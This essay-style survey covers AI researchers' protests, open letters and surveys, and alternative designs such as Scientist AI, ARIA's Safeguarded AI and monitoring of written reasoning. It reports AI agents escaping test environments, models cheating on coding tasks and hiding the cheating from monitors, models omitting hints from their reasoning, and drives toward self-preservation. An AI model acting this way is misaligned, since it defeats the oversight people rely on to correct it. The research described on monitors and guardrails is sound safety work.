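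Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real but planned to take the shares for now because he wanted to be able to donate, support a family and change careers later. He also saw a problem with a general rule that only safety staff give up their shares. Shares make up a large part of pay at these companies, so safety jobs would pay much less than capability jobs, and researchers interested in both would have a reason to choose capabilities. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash, although people can be afraid of losing a salary too.

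### Entering the field and leaving a company

Many safety researchers start in a training programme. One of these, the MATS fellowship, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds. Of the 72 who replied, 78 percent were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, some of them independently, and about 1 percent were working on capabilities. These figures probably make the programme look more effective than it is. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, those who had left the field had less reason to answer, and some of those working in the field would have entered it anyway.

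Resignations have had very different results. In the most consequential case, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and started a competing company in 2021. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and said its safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

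Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge in public attention that grew further when chief executives of frontier developers called for a slowdown. Many people were already alarmed because AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer, so it is hard to say how much of the reaction was due to Coxon.

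Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. According to The State of AI, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10 percent. At Anthropic, at least, a senior researcher can say such things without leaving. Quitting is more convincing to outsiders because it costs the researcher money. But a researcher can quit only once, and then loses access to the models and to the people who make decisions about them.

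### Collective statements from 2015 to 2025

Researchers who privately worry about AGI may not know how many colleagues feel the same. They can learn this from a joint statement, which matters because a professional norm is stronger when people expect others to uphold it. A signature is better evidence of concern when the signer would have to give up more if the statement's request were granted.

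| Statement | Main request | Signatures | Who would have to give something up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | 11,251 | Nobody |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Follow 23 principles | Over 5,000 | Developers, with no deadline or penalty |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 30,000 | Developers, immediately |
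| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | Several hundred at first | Nobody in particular |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Ban superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 134,015 | Developers, for as long as it takes |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Prepare the means to control the pace of AI development | 1,324 by 2 August | Developers, if governments later use those means |
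| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power | Over 1,000 by 24 November | Anthropic |

The signature totals are not comparable, because anyone could sign some of these statements, while only employees of frontier AI companies could sign Pacing the Frontier.

The 2015 letter called for safety research alongside capability research, so people with opposite views of the danger could support it. The signers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Nick Bostrom, the head of Nvidia and DeepMind's three founders. Oren Etzioni also signed, and a year later he argued that AI more than 25 years away wasn't worth attention. The institute made its first grants within months of the letter, and two of the signers, Sutskever and Elon Musk,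 helped found OpenAI that December.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. It kept only principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported, which encouraged general wording. An AI developer could endorse these principles without changing its plans, whereas the biologists had agreed to put off particular experiments. The first principle was that researchers should aim for "beneficial" intelligence, and experts who talked to the institute disagreed about that word. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, thought its meaning was unclear because few things benefit everybody. John Havens, who led an engineering ethics initiative, liked it because it forces people to say whom they mean to benefit. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018.

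The pause letter of March 2023 was much more specific. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and its signers included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Musk. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't pause voluntarily. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk founded a new developer, xAI, the same year. The letter did get politicians and newspapers to discuss a slowdown seriously.

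Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but did not require signers to slow down. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists four of Anthropic's leaders among the signers, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The statement probably helped make the subject respectable for governments, though ChatGPT's success had also caught their attention.

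The 2025 statement went furthest, and several employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. When a commenter asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed, he said he supported the right kind of global prohibition but had not worked out how much public support to require for an otherwise safe technology. A similar demand reached Congress a year later in the Ban Superintelligence Act, although the incidents of summer 2026 may have contributed more to the bill than the signatures did.

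### Pacing the Frontier

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a more cautious request published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies ask the American government to back an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

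The signers ask for tools that would let governments and companies change the pace of AI development later if they had to, not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause. An employee could therefore sign without believing that the present pace was too fast. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing such tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

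Most signatures arrived on the first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list made that day, with 1,134 signers. By 2 August, the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324, 17 percent more. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief executive, and Mark Chen of OpenAI.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening:

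| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

LinkedIn gives a rough count of a company's employees. The study by John Ioannidis described earlier put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500, which would mean that nearly 8 percent of them signed. The staff totals also include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher.

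People who didn't sign may have disagreed, or may not have seen the request in time. Management's attitude could have raised or lowered the number of signers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, which made it safer to sign, and some staff may have signed because their bosses supported it. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous, which suggests that many still saw some risk in signing.

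Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the statement for playing down the danger. It opened by saying that a much better future was "not guaranteed", which he thought was a mild way to describe experts' disagreement over how likely AI is to destroy civilisation. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi shared some of these complaints but thought the organisers were right to use milder wording, since fewer people would have signed a stronger statement. The milder wording won over executives who had never endorsed a pause. It also left open what would count as a reason to slow down, and the signers could easily disagree about that when the time came.

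Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, declared his support a week later (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). The signers have received more official attention than the people who asked for a pause in 2023. They do not yet have a mechanism that could slow anything down, and September's White House accord doesn't provide one.

### Whether signers speak for the profession

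People choose whether to sign public statements, so even a long list of signatories can misrepresent a field. Surveys are a better guide, although researchers also choose whether to answer them. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those they had contacted. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad.

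About 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Respondents disagreed much more about speed. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose slower than the current pace, 27 percent the current pace, and 38 percent faster. Going by these figures, most of the field shared the position of the 2015 letter, and about a third shared that of the pause letter.

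The survey is three years old, and AI systems now do much of the research that respondents were doing themselves. More recently, in the 2025 interviews on automating AI research mentioned earlier, 20 of 25 researchers called such automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That is the worry behind Pacing the Frontier. But 25 selected people can't represent a profession of many thousands, and someone can share the worry without supporting a particular remedy. A new survey would need to ask about preparing for a slowdown separately from slowing down now, because someone could reasonably favour only the first.

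### The split between ethics and safety

The pause letter also exposed a division among people who want AI companies to be more careful. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future systems. They wanted regulators to address what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and producing synthetic text and images that reinforce discrimination. They work in a field usually called AI ethics, which studies bias, fairness and accountability in systems that people use today. AI safety researchers more often study loss of control, deception and catastrophe.

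Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified them by keywords, and mapped who had written papers with whom. They found that 83.1 percent of links between authors stayed within one field. For every 100 links between two safety researchers, their figures imply about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the fields:

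share within one field = (100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) ≈ 83%

If two fields of equal size mixed at random, about 50 percent of links would fall within one field. The links between the fields depend on few people. Five percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of these links, and without the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within one field rises to 90.7 percent.

The division may be less complete than the 83.1 percent figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used keywords from both fields. A single keyword was enough to count, so many of them may have had only a passing interest in the other field. But the 83.1 percent figure is consistent only with a calculation that uses two groups, so it depends on how Roytburg and Miller treated authors who had used keywords from both.

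Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people AI already harms, and so postpones justice until speculative dangers are gone. Safety researchers often find that calls for justice or inclusion are too general to tell an engineer what to change in a model. The first complaint is partly testable. Safety papers have not crowded out ethics papers at the conferences Silva and Oduro studied, but their figures can't show whether safety has drawn money or political attention away from ethics.

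In 2018, Baum saw an earlier version of this dispute, between people focused on present AI and people focused on its distant future. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum traced part of the dispute to a shared principle that every life should count equally. People who oppose racial bias in sentencing hold that principle, and someone who also applies it to future generations may conclude that distant catastrophes matter more than present bias.

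Without trying to settle which side was right, he suggested that everyone who cares about AI's effects on society could work together to spread the norm that researchers are responsible for those effects, develop techniques that make any AI more beneficial, and support policies that cover both present and future systems. He expected that emphasising present AI would often work best, because researchers and politicians are more interested in it. A rule that lets outside auditors examine models would fit his proposal, since one auditor could look for racial bias and another for deception. It would be harder to agree on how to divide a fixed budget between work on bias and work on deception.

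### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026, people from both fields signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised. The statement declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The signers included Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on AI ethics, Soares, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a harsh critic of the philosophy behind much safety research. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. The signers disagreed about whether AI development should be faster or slower.

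*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' three main charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The signers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single it out because it alone presents itself as a safety company, which is also the main reason safety-minded researchers give for working there. Three and a half years earlier, Anthropic's leaders had signed the same nonprofit's warning about extinction.

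About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than 1,000 by 24 November. Investors were not visibly deterred. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic went public the day after the statement appeared and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. The statement could have more effect on researchers choosing an employer, especially those who, like Carlsmith, were already unsure whether the company does more good than harm.

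## Choosing which kind of AI system to build

Most people who resign in protest or sign open letters want AI companies to slow down or take more care. Some researchers instead want them to build a different kind of system. If a safer design could do most of the same useful tasks, developers could improve safety while keeping most of what their customers pay for.

### Russell's proposal to change the goal

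In 2014 Stuart Russell joined an online discussion about whether fears of AI were a myth. He thought regulating basic research was infeasible and misdirected, and proposed that the field change its goal from pure intelligence to "intelligence that is provably aligned with human values." Nielsen quotes this passage as an early statement of the alignment problem.

AI researchers had mostly worked on maximisation, in which a person supplies an objective and the machine looks for the action with the highest expected score. Russell pointed out that a machine can get better at maximising without making better decisions, because the objective may be wrong. Optimisers often set whatever the objective omits to an extreme value. Suppose a program divides 100 units of power between a factory's machines and its ventilation, and output grows with the square root of the machines' power. Giving ventilation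 ten units would reduce output by only about 5 percent, but a program that counts only output will give it nothing. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help with its task.

He suggested that machines learn what people want by watching them. A household robot would see its owner make coffee in the morning and infer that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want any itself. He admitted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, which makes their behaviour an imperfect guide. But he expected companies to have good commercial reasons to solve the problem before they sold domestic robots. He also thought a machine that was unsure about human values and averse to risk would ask people before doing anything serious.

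Developers now routinely train models on human preferences, which is close to part of what Russell wanted. Nobody has proved that a general-purpose model is aligned, and it is hard to say what such a proof would have to show, because "human values" has no agreed mathematical definition and people's values conflict. Russell hoped AI researchers would treat alignment as part of their ordinary work, as fusion researchers treat containment. Safety papers were still a small minority in Silva and Oduro's count for 2025, so most of the field seems to treat alignment as a speciality.

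### Whether AGI should be the goal

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues, criticises the field's goal for different reasons. It argues that AGI is a poor guide to research even for people who aren't worried about catastrophe. The argument has six main premises:

| What good goal-setting needs | How the pursuit of AGI gets in the way |
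|---|---|
| Researchers know whether they agree | They use one word for different aims, which hides their disagreements |
| Experiments can refute a claim | "Progress towards AGI" is so vague that many results can seem to support it |
| People discuss the values behind a goal | Definitions of intelligence look purely technical, although they favour some abilities over others |
| Goals succeed on merit | Profit, luck and benchmark scores decide which goals researchers adopt |
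| Somebody decides what a system is for | The promise of generality lets developers postpone the decision, and engineers can't define normal operating conditions to test |
| Affected people and other disciplines take part | The need for enormous compute leaves the choice to a few companies |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to name specific goals, divide compute among many approaches, and involve users and experts from other fields. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest benefiting people.

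One possible reply is to define AGI better. Some researchers have proposed levels of AGI, each with its own risks, modelled on the levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work may avoid some of the problems. But they think that any single goal conflicts with variety, and that the term will keep adding to hype however carefully researchers define it.

Supporters of AGI can also reply that researchers have made very fast progress by organising around a general goal. Researchers once built separate systems for translation, programming and answering questions, and one language model now does all of these. The ambition to build AGI also attracted investors and staff who might not have come for a list of modest goals. This is a good reply to the charge that the goal has been unproductive, but much of the day-to-day coordination came from narrower targets, such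 as predicting the next word or raising a benchmark score, which researchers could keep without aiming at AGI. Fast progress is also a doubtful benefit if capabilities are already advancing faster than safety.

The history of neural networks, which most of the field once abandoned, supports pursuing a variety of approaches. A field that puts nearly all its resources into one approach may be neglecting the next good one. Several groups are now working on alternatives to the general-purpose agent.

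### Scientist AI: prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that explains and predicts the world but doesn't try to change it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They think today's models may acquire unwanted goals by imitating people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and through training that rewards the models for pleasing people or achieving results.

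The design starts with the data. Before training, a program would relabel most text as a record of what somebody said. "This chemical is safe" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that this chemical is safe", and the truth of the claim becomes a separate, unknown quantity. Suppose the chemical has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and the manufacturer would call it safe 95 percent of the time if it were and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. An imitator learns that manufacturers usually write "safe". A system that reasons about the truth computes

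probability that it is safe = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%

The manufacturer's claim has barely changed the estimate. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want the system to approximate this kind of calculation across a vast number of statements. Training would reward it only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after people act on its answers, so training would not reinforce misleading answers for getting results.

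A separate program would put questions to the predictor and decide whether to release the answers. To do so, it would ask the predictor how likely harm is if it releases an answer (p₁) and if it withholds it (p₀), and would withhold the answer if

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

If release raises the chance of harm from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the left side is about 2.3, which means the odds of harm are roughly ten times higher. The threshold α sets how much extra risk people will accept. The same check could block dangerous actions by ordinary AI agents.

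The safety argument concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious plot would need many wrong safety judgments that all fit together. If a plot needed 20 such errors and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 occurring would be one in 10²⁰.

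But a single hidden goal could cause all 20 errors at once, in which case their probabilities couldn't be multiplied together. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a goal would either show up in the system's explanations or produce a pattern of bad predictions, which training penalises. This is plausible but unproven for a large neural network. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper only lists requirements for the relabelling step, on which everything else depends.

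Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The claim is about how well the system predicts, and a good predictor may still be less useful than an agent. It could estimate whether a drug will work and suggest an experiment, but a person or another program would have to run it. According to Wiblin (2026), Bengio now believes he can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees, but the published proof doesn't cover that step.

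*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hadn't decided what its final product would be. The papers on LawZero's *Research* page include theory and experiments on existing language models, but no finished Scientist AI. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

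### Safeguarded AI: mathematical guarantees

Engineers can prove that some machines will stay within set limits. ARIA, the British research agency, wanted to bring this approach to AI and offer the kind of numerical safety guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Its Safeguarded AI programme needs a mathematical model of the part of the world in which a system acts, a precise definition of safety, and a proof that the system meets that definition. A computer can check the proof even if an untrusted AI system wrote it.

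One type of proof uses a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in any unsafe state, and on average it never rises from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no greater than the score at the start. Imagine a warehouse robot in a corridor with its dock at position 0 and a ledge at position 10. At each step it moves towards the dock with probability 2/3 and towards the ledge with probability 1/3, and it stops when it docks. The score 2ˣ⁻¹⁰, where x is its position, works because

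(1/3) × 2ˣ⁺¹⁻¹⁰ + (2/3) × 2ˣ⁻¹⁻¹⁰ = 2ˣ⁻¹⁰

At position 3 the score is 2⁻⁷, so the robot has at most a 0.8 percent chance of ever reaching the ledge. If the floor is slippery and the robot is equally likely to move either way, the true chance is 30 percent. The proof is still correct for the floor it assumed, but a guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as its model of the world. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, a team at the University of Birmingham is working on proofs of this type, which mathematicians call supermartingale certificates.

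In 2024 ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions in this way. It planned to give a nonprofit £18 million to develop the machine-learning side of the programme, but cancelled that work "as part of a strategic pivot", according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme is now building open-source tools that let fleets of AI agents write software and designs that come with proofs. More than ten theory projects are still active, but the gatekeeper originally planned for frontier AI has not been built.

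The new aim may be easier to achieve, because a program that controls a power station has a much clearer specification than a chatbot that will discuss anything. It also changes the programme's place in a strategy of differential technological development, since a gatekeeper would have made powerful AI itself safer, while verified software limits the damage that AI can do. ARIA now expects ordinary agents to help write that software. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete specification for open-ended work such as giving advice, so a developer who insisted on a proof would have to give up most of what customers use general models for.

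### Tools and narrow systems

A simpler way to limit an AI system is to give it less to do. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky proposed building AI systems as tools, like Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues list related limits, which include restricting a system's knowledge to one field, allowing it only a few actions, and keeping it from planning far ahead.

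Unlike the other two designs, narrow systems already work very well. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It can't send an email or decide to acquire more chips. But a narrow system can still be dangerous if its field is dangerous, as a program that designed new viruses would be.

Users of narrow systems give up convenience and breadth. A hospital that wants help with scans, staff schedules and letters to patients would need three narrow systems, but it could try using one general model for all three tasks. A short program can also turn a tool into an agent. The program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result to the model and repeats. A developer who sells access to a tool-like general model therefore can't ensure that customers will use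 it only as a tool.

### Restricting some capabilities and promoting others

Governments could apply the same idea to capabilities. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* criticises plans to put all frontier AI under one international project, because they would hold back useful systems along with dangerous ones. It proposes giving the project a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim at dangerous abilities. These include engineering pathogens and, most importantly, automating AI research or chip design, which Forethought expects would make progress too fast for people to keep control.

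Companies could train other large models, either with permission or under a law that forbids the dangerous abilities. Governments would also pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, through grants, prizes or promises to buy systems that meet a set standard. Forethought's examples include AI for forecasting, policy advice and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Forethought argues that companies would accept this more readily than a ban, and that countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could get most of the benefits.

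The plan depends on separating capabilities, and some separate much better than others. In August 2025 a team that included researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of such text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

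Automated AI research is much harder to remove, because it consists largely of programming, mathematics and planning experiments, which customers want for other purposes. Anthropic sells Claude for ordinary office and software work, and Claude also leads part of Anthropic's own research. The capability scores compared by Ren and colleagues suggest that many abilities rise together. A reader of Forethought's proposal asked how anyone would draw the line, and Forethought lists the danger that outsiders could retrain a permitted model to do prohibited work.

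Forethought replies that laws against fraud work without precisely listing every kind of fraud, and that inspectors would have only a handful of companies to watch. That may be enough to stop a company from openly training a model to do AI research, but it helps less when a company is honestly training a model to be excellent at programming. Regulators could instead restrict what people do with such a model, as the AI Futures Project's rule about older models would. Forethought's support for helpful capabilities doesn't depend on solving this problem, although a system that is good at brokering treaties might also be good at manipulating negotiators.

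### Keeping written reasoning readable

Developers can also make today's general models easier to supervise. On hard problems, a reasoning model uses the steps it writes out as working memory, so a model that is planning to cheat may write down the plan. In March 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment in which a weaker model monitored a stronger one for cheating on programming tasks. The weaker model caught 95 percent of cases when it could read the stronger model's reasoning, and 60 percent when it saw only the actions.

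When OpenAI penalised the model for writing about cheating, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This gives developers a reason not to train on the content of a model's reasoning, even when that reasoning looks bad. Anthropic found another weakness that spring when it added hints to test questions. In cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. However, a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. Google DeepMind reported in July 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding their intentions on tasks too hard to do without written reasoning.

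That month Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 co-authors asked developers to preserve this opportunity. The co-authors included Bengio, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Mark Chen of OpenAI. They wanted developers to measure how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning and to publish the results with each new model. They also wanted developers to consider those results when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it, but they didn't ask anyone to rule out a more efficient design.

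OpenAI has done part of this. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported signs of deception in 2.1 percent of the model's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8 percent for the earlier model o3. In December it published 13 tests of how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it used more compute, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax".

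Efficiency pushes developers toward models whose reasoning is harder for people to read. In January 2025, DeepSeek found that a model mixed languages in its reasoning when trained only to get correct answers. The company added a reward for sticking to one language and accepted slightly worse performance. OpenAI's o3 also came to use ordinary words in ways that readers struggled to interpret.

A larger threat is reasoning that never becomes text. In December 2024 researchers at Meta described a method called Coconut, in which a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing words. On a mathematics test, a small model using Coconut needed about a third as many steps as it did with written reasoning, but scored 34 percent instead of 43 percent. On a logic test that required planning, it scored 97 percent with Coconut and 78 percent with written reasoning.

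Suppose a better version matched written reasoning on every task and cut the reasoning to a third of its length. If reasoning made up 80 percent of the text a company's models produced, the company could serve about twice as many requests with the same chips. Under the norm, it would have to turn down that saving, while its rivals might not. Customers might not notice if a company broke the norm, because some developers show them only a summary of the reasoning, partly to keep competitors from copying it. Published tests would let other researchers see the breach. The norm is easy to follow as long as written reasoning works best, but it will be harder to follow when another method works better.

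Scientist AI would be designed so that people can read its reasoning. Its predictor could support an answer with a chain of plain statements, each with its own probability, and training would penalise inconsistent statements. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network might still contain beliefs that it can't express in words.

### Whether goal-directed systems will win anyway

The main objection to all these designs is that general systems that pursue goals will outcompete them. An agent can gather its own information, try something and correct its mistakes without waiting for a person. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools would therefore tend to become agents. Bengio himself calls the commercial pressure to automate work "irresistible", according to Fortune (2026). Critics quoted by Wiblin add that Scientist AI may arrive too late and that matching the frontier costs too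 much. LawZero (2026) says Canada and Germany have promised it up to CAN$300 million. That is about US$216 million, which would pay for roughly 16 days of research compute at OpenAI's 2024 rate of spending.

The objection is weaker where customers only want an answer. A biologist who wants the shape of a protein gains little from a system that can also book flights. Narrow systems can win such markets without protective rules, though general models will compete with them as they improve.

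It also assumes that the buyer doesn't pay for the harm. Suppose an agent earns a company $100 a month more than doing without AI, and a safer tool earns it $70. The agent also has a 0.1 percent chance each month of causing $100,000 of damage, for an expected loss of $100. If the company pays for all the damage, it should choose the tool. If it pays for less than 30 percent, it will choose the agent, even though society would be better off with the tool. Liability law and insurance can therefore change which design companies choose, and Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI. Liability and insurance work less well for a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

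A rule that binds every competitor could remove the disadvantage directly, for example by requiring an independent guardrail on any agent that can spend money or change software. Agents and safer designs would then complement each other. The guardrail would also raise false alarms. If an agent takes a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, a guardrail that is right 99 percent of the time will block 99 of the harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Somebody would have to review the blocked actions or accept the delay.

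The guardrail must also be able to interpret what the agent is doing. A predictor several years behind the frontier could detect an attempt to delete a database but might miss a plan spread over weeks of apparently harmless steps. LawZero therefore needs its system to improve along with the agents it will monitor, and in July 2026 it accepted donated computing resources from Nvidia to train and test the core components. A guardrail that works well will also make companies more willing to deploy agents, which could expand the market for the systems LawZero was founded to replace.
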